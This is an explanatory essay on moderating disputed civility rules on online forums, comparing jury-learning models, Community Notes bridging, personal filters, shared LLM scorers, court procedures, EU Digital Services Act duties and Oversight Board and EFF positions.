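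The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. The moderators gave people who weren't white 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, and raters had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest. However, this comparison changed the model as well as the jury, so the jury's composition may account for only part of the 14%. The researchers could show that the changed verdicts were closer to what those jurors would say, but not that they were better.

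### Do demographics predict a person's judgment?

The moderators filled their seats by race, gender and political affiliation. This makes sense if these traits help predict how a person will judge a comment, but recent evidence suggests that they often help little.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The tasks included judging offensiveness and politeness. Some versions of the model received each rater's age, gender, race and education, while others received an identification number, which let the model learn that person's habits from their other ratings.

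When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, including their demographics helped a little, and including their identification numbers helped much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, adding demographics hardly improved on using the text alone.

The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data. The combination identified each of these people, so the model could learn one person's habits without learning anything about a group. The same effect may have helped a version of the jury model that was given raters' groups but not their identities. Its error was 0.81, lower than the standard classifier's 0.90, but it used seven attributes per person and seems to have been tested on people whose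 other ratings were in its training data.

These findings are compatible with real differences between groups. In Chen and Lee's study, women called for removal slightly more often than men, but both groups did so for only about a third of divisive comments. That difference can matter across thousands of decisions, but a model predicting one person's vote from gender alone should predict "keep" for both men and women.

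The evidence on demographics is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only US raters and mainly one family of models, and they cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics were more useful than identification numbers. Xu and Jurgens report in their 2026 survey that group identity seems to matter more for socially charged judgments, such as toxicity, than for tasks like comparing the meanings of words. They also cite a finding that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Vecchi and colleagues found that raters' attitudes, experience of online discussion and views on AI affected how readily they called for moderation, and that demographics alone couldn't explain the differences. A forum that wants to represent members who dislike sarcasm would probably do better to ask members about sarcasm than about their age.

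### Bridging: looking for agreement between camps

Bridging infers from past ratings who usually disagrees with whom, so nobody has to name the groups, and it rewards whatever both sides approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays the ones that pass. The post stays up either way. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, reports that Meta also uses bridging, in a programme modelled on X's.

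Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the programme's original name, set out the model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

This predicts how rater u will rate note n, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is how helpful the note seems once the model has accounted for its raters' leniency and viewpoints. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale centered on zero. Their product is positive if the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative if they're on opposite sides.

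The model adjusts all these numbers to fit the ratings, without any information about people's politics. It also penalizes large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_u and f_n. So if one camp's enthusiasm can explain a note's support, the model tends to put that support into f_n instead of i_n. To get a high i_n, a note needs helpful ratings from people with different positions.

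For example, suppose μ is 0.3, i_u is 0 for everyone, and raters fall into two camps, one with f_u = 0.5 and the other with f_u = −0.5. Note P has i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0, so its predicted rating is 0.75 in both camps. Note Q has i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.8, so its predicted rating is 0.8 in the first camp and 0 in the second. If 90% of raters are in the first camp, Q averages 0.72, almost as high as P. But the published cut-off for displaying a note is an i_n of at least 0.40, so X would show P and not Q.

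Bridging replaced a rule that displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter, people who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree, though the difference was only about 26% in a later survey. Readers also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful, by about 10 points among Republicans and about three among Democrats.

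People's positions carry over from one subject to another. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the raters would rate the notes on those subjects. Knowing the positions reduced the prediction error by 29% for COVID and 26% for Ukraine. But the method needs some ratings of a note to place it on the scale, so it can't score a comment that nobody has rated.

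### When the camps stay divided

If a note's i_n is −0.08 or lower, the original model labels it "not helpful". It labels notes between the two cut-offs "needs more ratings", and the public doesn't see them. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that X had displayed 12% of notes claiming that a post was misleading and rejected 3%. The other 85% remained undecided, some because the camps disagreed and others because too few people had rated them.

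More recent data look similar. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each from June 2026 and found that X had published 10.9% of them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Bridging therefore works best on subjects where the camps already agree, which is a serious limitation for a rule like "be civil".

A forum that used bridging for removals would need a default for comments the camps disagree about. If both camps have to agree before a comment is removed, the "genius" reply stays, but so does abuse that one camp enjoys. If both have to agree before a comment can stay, either camp can silence the other. When raters disagree, Community Notes leaves the post without a note, which favours the person who wrote it.

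The model also has to represent a disagreement before it can find agreement across it. X's model places everyone on a single scale, which in the United States mostly follows left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

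Adding the second scale to the model wouldn't get these notes published, because their i_n would still be low. X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides or just one. A small minority's views may be even harder to represent, since the model uses the scale that explains the most ratings. If 2% of users object to a slur that everyone else tolerates, their objection may hardly affect the model's scale.

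*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines how Community Notes changed after bridging replaced the old rule in February 2022. Contributors formed less distinct camps, even though negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 160 notes the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). Bridging also left more notes undecided. Other changes at Twitter could have contributed to these results, although the camps also weakened among people who took part in both periods.

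Requiring raters to agree delays the decision. In early 2025, half of the notes that X displayed appeared more than 15 hours after the post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. With a similar delay on a forum, most arguments would be over before raters agreed about the insult that started them.

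Outsiders can check Community Notes, which is an advantage over most moderation systems. X publishes the code and the ratings, and when *Request a Note* (2025) ran the algorithm, 99.7% of its results matched X's.

### Separate scorers and personal filters

Juries and bridging still produce one result for everybody. A platform could instead give each community its own scorer, or each reader a filter. Suppose 40% of forum members (group A) want the "genius" reply removed and the other 60% (group B) want to keep it.

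| Arrangement | What happens to the reply | Members who get the result they want |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Stays for everyone | 60% |
| Jury with eight seats for A and four for B | Disappears for everyone | 40% |
| Bridging, where removal needs both groups | Stays for everyone | 60% |
| Separate forums with separate scorers | Disappears in A's forum, would stay in B's | 100% |
| A filter for each reader | A's members don't see it, B's members do | 100% |

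The last two rows assume that the scorers predict everyone's views correctly. Kim and colleagues' subreddit classifiers showed that this is partly realistic for community scorers, though they learned to predict moderators' decisions, not members' wishes. Giving each community its own scorer also leaves disagreements within the community unresolved. Someone who dislikes the sarcasm on one news forum can move to a gentler one only if one exists and has enough members to be worth joining.

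A personal filter could use the same formula as Community Notes. Bridging displays a note based on i_n, which is the same for everyone, whereas a filter would use the whole predicted rating for one reader, including f_u·f_n. Streaming services use similar models to recommend films. For new comments, the filter would have to work from the text, as the jury model does. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that it would also need examples of the reader's own judgments, since knowing the reader's age and gender wouldn't improve its predictions much.

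Filters suit the "genius" reply fairly well if the harm is that it drives some readers away, because those readers can hide it while others enjoy the joke. But conversations become confusing when people reply to comments that others can't see, and someone has to choose a default for visitors who haven't set up a filter. A filter also wouldn't satisfy a member who objects to contempt on principle, because they care about what happens on the forum as well as what appears on their own screen.

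Other decisions can't be split between readers. If a post gives somebody's home address, hiding it from that person doesn't stop strangers from turning up at the door. A call to harass someone does harm through the readers who choose to see it. A moderator also has to decide whether to ban the author, and a ban applies across the whole forum. The forum needs one standard for these decisions, even if it uses filters for ordinary rudeness.

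### Does choosing the jury just move the dispute?

If members can't agree whether the "genius" reply is civil, they may not agree on how many seats group A should get either. People who want more removals will ask for more seats for the groups they expect to vote for removal. The operator could also choose the seats to get a particular result.

Gordon and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee fair results, and warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. But they argue that every scorer trained on people's labels already has an implicit jury, which nobody chose openly. In their dataset, it was 74% white. They recommend that organizations publish the jury's composition and let the people affected challenge it and try alternatives. In their imagined example, the founder of a news-sharing site invites members to test different juries on comments and agree on one.

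The reply is partly persuasive. Arguing once about the seats is more manageable than arguing about every comment, and members may be more willing to compromise on a rule that will apply to their own comments as well as their opponents'. But the tools that make the choice transparent also make it easier to manipulate. A faction could run last month's comments through a hundred possible juries and propose the one that removes the most of its rivals' posts. The forum could make this harder by deciding how to allocate seats before anyone sees the results, for example by drawing jurors at random from its members. Random selection, however, would bring the forum back to something close to a majority vote, with the same disadvantages for minorities.

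Bridging has the same problem, because someone still decides whose disagreement counts, even though nobody allocates seats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the platform chooses the cut-offs and penalties that determine how much polarizing content stays unresolved. The original system also ignored raters whose ratings matched too few of the provisional verdicts. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes together excluded about half of the raters. Outsiders can see how these decisions are made because the code is public.

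### Do predicted votes stereotype people?

A jury with a seat for "a Black woman" could use one predicted opinion to represent all Black women. Members of the same group often disagree, so the prediction may be wrong for many of them. Because the model predicts their vote without asking them, a bad prediction can attribute to a minority a view that most of its members reject.

Gordon and colleagues designed their model with this risk in mind. It uses actual raters' past labels to predict their votes, draws many people for the same seat, and shows where each one stands within the group. It leaves a seat empty if the dataset has too few matching people. This is considerably better than asking a language model to answer as a Black woman would. Orlikowski and colleagues point to earlier evidence that chatbots given a demographic description tend to settle on a single answer, which hides the variety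 of opinion within a group.

The safeguards are weaker when there is little data about each person. Most raters in the jury dataset had labelled about 20 comments, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned from similar people. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for groups with sparse data may reflect stereotypes. An average error of 0.61 is also large when a comment counts as toxic at a rating of 1 or more. Drawing many juries cancels out some mistakes about individuals, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes about most of a group.

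The forum can check for such mistakes by asking members to rate a few hundred new comments and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions. It should report the results separately for each group, because a low average error could hide a high one for the smallest group. If the predictions for group A are poor, giving group A more seats would only give more weight to the model's mistakes about them. The forum would do better to ask some members to vote on the contested comments themselves.

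## Can consistency and a fair procedure make up for a disputed standard?

If the news forum lets members vote on contested comments, two people can post the same sarcastic reply and get different results. Suppose 55% of members would remove "Did you even read the article, genius?", and one randomly chosen member decides each case. Two identical replies then get opposite verdicts about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), and letting panels of three vote barely changes this. The same member may also judge the same reply differently on another day.

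The best argument for using an automated scorer on subjective rules is that it can apply them consistently. With fixed settings, it gives the same words nearly the same score every time, and personal friendships don't affect the result. People who dislike its standard can at least learn it and write accordingly.

### What counts as a like case?

Treating like cases alike requires deciding which cases are alike. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, point out that people or cases are alike only with respect to some purpose. In their example, a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. On the forum, calling an old friend "genius" and calling a stranger "genius" are alike under a rule about language but not under a rule about contempt. A scorer given only the text has to treat the two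 remarks as alike, so the question is settled before any scoring begins. A moderator who keeps one reply and removes the other may look inconsistent but be applying the rule against contempt correctly.

A scorer can also be consistently wrong about one group. Suppose a quarter of the forum's moderators mistake friendly remarks in a certain dialect for rudeness. A member who writes in that dialect loses about a quarter of those remarks, and the other moderators may notice and object. If a scorer makes the same mistake every time, the member loses all of those remarks.

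Consistent mistakes are easier to fix once somebody finds them. The forum could correct one scorer in an afternoon, but would have to persuade its moderators one at a time. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar point about hiring. They argue that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect because outcomes follow directly from its rankings. But consistency helps in these ways only if somebody looks for the mistakes.

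### The same sentence in seven systems

Replacing 20 moderators with one scorer removes the differences between moderators, but the owner still has to choose the scorer. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much that choice matters. They built sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. They added some positive and neutral sentences and ran the full set of more than 1.3 million through seven systems.

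The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the moderation tool of Mistral, a French AI company. The table shows six systems' average scores when the same hateful phrases targeted two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
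| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Different averages don't prove that the systems would remove different posts, because each system scores on its own scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's tool flags text that scores above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags text above about 0.40. Comparing the two columns is more informative. OpenAI's tool scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as the same attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's tool scored them nearly the same. Both patterns are defensible, because many hate speech policies protect religion but not political outlook, and a community could reasonably decide to protect both.

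The systems differed even more on positive sentences about hateful groups. Mistral's tool scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. Mistral's scores seem to depend on the group's name, and OpenAI's on the sentiment of the sentence. People could disagree about whether praise for the Klan is itself hate speech, yet each tool scores such praise very consistently.

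Some models also seemed to apply different cut-offs to different groups. Fasching and Lelkes asked four language models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, then estimated the score at which the verdict changed. For Mistral Large, this cut-off was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for sentences with anti-Black slurs, so a sentence scoring 0.5 could count as hate speech in the first group but not in the second. These estimates are less reliable than the scores, because there are few unflagged sentences to help locate the cut-off when a model flags nearly every sentence about a group, and because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

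The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's own idea of it. A forum would normally supply its rule. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the policy of the social network Bluesky and detailed labelling rules from a moderation vendor, a total of 177 rules in about 3,000 words. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label, with agreement of 0.78 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

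A detailed policy probably removes much of the disagreement between models, though the two studies also used different models and posts. Six of the nine categories in the Bluesky sample concerned sexual material, graphic images or self-harm, which may be easier to agree on than incivility. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed despite sharing a policy, Gemma often called the post rude and Qwen called it safe. Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged these cases independently and agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time.

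### One scorer on every forum

Creel and Hellman explain why it might be worse for platforms to agree on a single scorer than to use scorers that give different answers. They argue that one arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anybody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but rejected applicants can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, the same applicant may be shut out everywhere. The usual fairness metrics can miss this, because two groups can have equal error rates while the same individuals are rejected every time.

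Suppose 30% of possible scorers would mislabel a certain member's style as rude, and the member tries five forums. If the forums share one scorer, there is a 30% chance that the member is mislabeled on all five. If each forum has its own independently built scorer, that chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, but the chance of being mislabeled on at least one forum rises to 83%. Either way, the member is mislabeled on 1.5 forums on average. Sharing a scorer therefore concentrates the same average number of errors on fewer people.

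Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a way to measure this concentration:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

H is 1 if people fail everywhere only as often as chance would predict. If five forums each fail 30% of people independently, the share who fail at all five is 0.3^5, or 0.00243. If the forums share one scorer, that share is 0.3, and H is about 123. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased H. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task. Forums that start from the same LLM judge but adapt it separately might therefore fail the same people less often.

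Hedden and Raghavan think that critics have exaggerated the danger. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, since a firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on its list. They concede that this doesn't hold if firms hire everybody who scores above a fixed threshold. Moderation is closer to the threshold case because a forum has no fixed number of places for comments. Removing one comment doesn't make room for another, and a member whose comment the shared scorer wrongly rejects doesn't move up a list.

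The stakes are usually lower in moderation, though. Creel and Hellman say that exclusion is less serious in areas of life that matter less than work or credit. Having a joke removed from one forum is trivial, but a journalist who loses access to every large platform may lose their livelihood.

Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between equally good algorithms for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the two best algorithms each find nine of them, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. Using one algorithm everywhere would exclude either Alice or Juan from every job, while random choice gives both a chance.

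On a forum, choosing a scorer at random would make decisions depend on luck again, which the scorer was supposed to prevent. Someone whose reply was removed could also repost it until a more lenient scorer came up. Having each forum choose one scorer and keep it would be less awkward. Members would then get consistent treatment within a forum, and people whom one scorer misreads could move to another forum.

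Creel and Hellman also accept that an employer may wrong applicants by announcing criteria, letting them rely on those criteria, and then using different ones. A community rule is an announced criterion too, so a member who took care to follow "be civil" and lost a comment because of a quirk in the scorer has a legitimate complaint, even if no other forum would have removed the comment.

### How courts apply disputed standards

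Courts have enforced vague standards for centuries. In negligence cases, they ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, a question on which reasonable people disagree. US obscenity law relies openly on local opinion. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a work is obscene only if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and appeals to a prurient interest in sex in the judgment of "the average person, applying contemporary community standards." The Court refused to require one national standard, so a jury in Mississippi may find a work obscene that a jury in Las Vegas would tolerate.

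Several things limit a jury's use of that power. State law has to specify the kinds of sexual conduct it covers. Jurors consider the whole work and hear both sides. A convicted defendant can appeal. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown the film *Carnal Knowledge*, holding that juries don't have unlimited discretion to decide what is patently offensive. Judges also publish their reasons, and later courts have to follow a binding precedent or explain why the new case is different. Voters who dislike the result can elect legislators to change the law.

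Even with these safeguards, four of the nine justices dissented in *Miller*. Justice Brennan argued in a companion case that the concept of obscenity was too vague to give people fair notice of what was illegal. Courts therefore show that a society can live with a disputed standard even when a good procedure does not end the dispute. Their safeguards also differ by stage, since judges give reasons for their decisions but jurors normally do not.

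A scorer can supply some of these safeguards. It can follow precedents, in a limited sense, if the prompt includes past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared this method, which they likened to common law, with giving models the written policy, which they likened to civil law. For the best model, Gemini 3.5, past decisions worked about as well as the policy on random posts (F1 of 0.59 versus 0.60), but using them took longer and cost nearly three times as much.

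Most models did best when shown the most typical examples of each violation. When shown the past violations most similar to the new post, which is closer to how a lawyer would look for precedents, they flagged too many posts, often as "rude". One possible reason is that the similar examples were all violations, while the acceptable examples came from the accounts of verified organisations. A court would also consider similar cases that the defendant won. The forum could likewise show the LLM judge sarcastic replies that moderators had kept.

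An LLM judge can also give a reason for every removal, which volunteers rarely have time to do. But a reason doesn't limit the judge much if it could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed, both cited the same policy in support, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its score. A human judge's reasons matter partly because another court can reject them and because they affect how the judge must decide the next case.

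An appeal decided by the same scorer isn't meaningful, because the same model will usually give the same answer for the same text. The author needs a way to add facts, such as a friendship with the person who received the reply, and a reviewer who can reach a different conclusion. People also have to be accountable for the scorer, since members can complain to the forum's owner or leave, but can't hold the scorer itself responsible.

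### Legitimacy and perceived fairness

*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) uses the comparison with courts to argue that researchers worry too much about accuracy. Platforms have private power over people's speech without a constitution or an election to authorise it, so they have to justify how they use it. Under the paper's proposal, decisions on easy cases, which have clear answers, should be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, where facts are complex or values conflict, people may never agree on which answer is accurate, so the platform should give good reasons and let users take part in the decision.

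On this view, LLMs are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users participate. The paper treats their advantage in accuracy as less important because they are slower and more expensive than older tools on easy cases, and accuracy is less relevant to hard ones. Cost will matter less as models get cheaper, but accuracy will still be less relevant to hard cases.

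The difficulty is in telling easy cases from hard ones. System One, the model that Yadav tested, was often confident about comments that split people evenly, so a forum that relied on that confidence would treat many hard cases as easy. Raters who share a misreading of a dialect can also mistake a hard case for an easy one, and someone who wrote a friendly remark then won't get the careful hearing that the paper reserves for hard cases. Commenters should therefore be able to challenge a decision to treat their case as easy.

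Research on procedural justice suggests that people care about more than the verdict. Barnoy (2026) writes in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* that this research considers several things central to whether users see moderation as legitimate, including the chance to be heard, neutrality, respectful treatment and an explanation.

The direct evidence on moderation is mixed. In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. This is a correlation, and communities that explain their removals may also make better decisions.

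In an experiment reported in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios found that none of the appeal designs they tested made people see an automated decision as fairer than when there was no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but they also had broader objections to the use of automation and to content moderation itself, which a form for contesting one removal doesn't address.

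In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than either algorithms or juries of users. Whether they agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found it more than who had made it. A fair procedure may therefore improve perceived fairness least when people lose a case they feel strongly about, which is when a forum most needs it to help.

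A jury might still make different decisions from the professionals. Barnoy compared the judgments of 863 registered users of a US publisher's comment section with those of its AI system and professional moderators, using real comments that involved violence, doxxing, hate speech, sexual explicitness or personal attacks. Users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and their choices matched the AI system's more closely than the moderators'. But the AI system only sorted comments into those to publish immediately and those to hold for review, while the moderators made the final decision to publish or block. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI system would have made better final decisions, even by the users' standard.

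Perceived fairness is also only a rough guide to actual fairness. An LLM that writes polite, persuasive explanations might lead people to accept more removals without improving any of the decisions.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made several of these safeguards legal duties. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates companies that carry or host other people's content. Three of its articles are most relevant here.

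Article 14 requires a provider to explain its restrictions on what users may post and the tools it uses to enforce them, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The language must be clear, plain and "unambiguous". "Be civil" is plain, but it's hard to call it unambiguous when members disagree about whether sarcasm is civil. Adding examples would strengthen the forum's position. Article 14 also requires providers to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for everyone's rights, including users' freedom of expression.

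Article 17 generally requires a hosting service to send the user a specific explanation when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule applied, why the post breaks it, and how to challenge the result. There are exceptions, such as for deceptive bulk advertising. For the "genius" reply, a message saying only "You broke our civility rule" would omit most of this information.

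Article 20 requires online platforms to give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, through an internal system. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform left the post up. The platform must handle complaints without discrimination or arbitrariness. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20 but not from Articles 14 and 17.

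A platform can therefore let a scorer make the first decision alone, as long as people are involved in handling complaints. The wording doesn't specify how much those people must do. Someone who approves a model's draft answer after ten seconds is technically involved, but gives the author little of what an appeal is meant to provide. The law also leaves most of the choice of standard to the platform. It can require the forum to explain why it considers "genius" uncivil, but it doesn't determine whether that judgment is correct.

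### The Oversight Board and the EFF

Meta created the Oversight Board to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram independently of the company. In March 2026, its co-chairs responded to Meta's plans for AI moderation with *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but said that independent and transparent oversight is necessary whether people or AI moderate. They also asked Meta to audit the models' actual performance regularly and publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

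The Oversight Board hasn't yet published detailed recommendations. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, it announced research that should lead to guidance for the whole industry. It also asked the public for advice on when a model should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how to audit these systems. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which should make its advice better informed, though outsiders won't be able to check everything behind it.

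The EFF wants automation to help human moderators, not replace them. It says users should be able to add context to an appeal, and human moderators should decide it promptly. This goes further than Article 20, which requires human supervision but lets a model do much of the work. The EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices to favour or disfavour particular speech.

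The EFF shares Creel and Hellman's worry about uniformity. It quotes a 2025 declaration in which free-expression representatives of the United Nations and three regional organisations warn that AI moderation risks the "homogenisation of expression". Expanding human appeals wouldn't solve this by itself, because most people never appeal, and a shared scorer would still decide their cases.

A right to appeal also does little for users if nobody answers. According to the EFF, researchers studying Arabic content moderation report that ways to correct mistakes have "all but collapsed". Meta told the Guardian that users can appeal, but Harrison Dupré quotes an employee who said that even people with contacts at the company struggle to reach anybody who can help.

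### A fair procedure for an unfair rule

Suppose the news forum adopts "polite tone" as its criterion, publishes the rule, explains each removal, and has conscientious people hear the appeals. Members who write in an informal dialect still have more comments removed than others, even if every explanation is accurate and every reviewer impartial. Many of them also lose their appeals, because the reviewers apply the same criterion. The procedure can even make the problem harder to see, since each removal looks justified on its own.

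Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose groups G and H each lose 20 harmless comments. G's members appeal half of their removals and H's members appeal only a tenth, perhaps because they expect to lose or don't like writing formal complaints. If reviewers restore 80% of the appealed comments in each group, G gets back eight and H gets back about two. Both groups had the same right to appeal, but 12 of G's comments and about 18 of H's stay wrongly removed.

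Procedure still matters despite this objection, because without published reasons H's members might never discover that "polite tone" was the cause. But an appeal limited to whether the scorer applied the rule correctly can't fix a bad rule. In the United States, a defendant in an obscenity case can argue both that the film isn't obscene and that the law itself is unconstitutional. Members of the forum need a similar way to challenge "polite tone" itself, with the challenge heard by people who can change it.

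They also need evidence that individual appeals don't provide. The owner could ask reviewers from both groups to examine a random sample of removals that nobody had appealed, and publish how many they would have restored for each group. In the example, the sample would reveal the appeals that H never made. If the reviewers disagreed about which comments were harmless, the owner could publish that too, and members would know which part of the rule to argue about.
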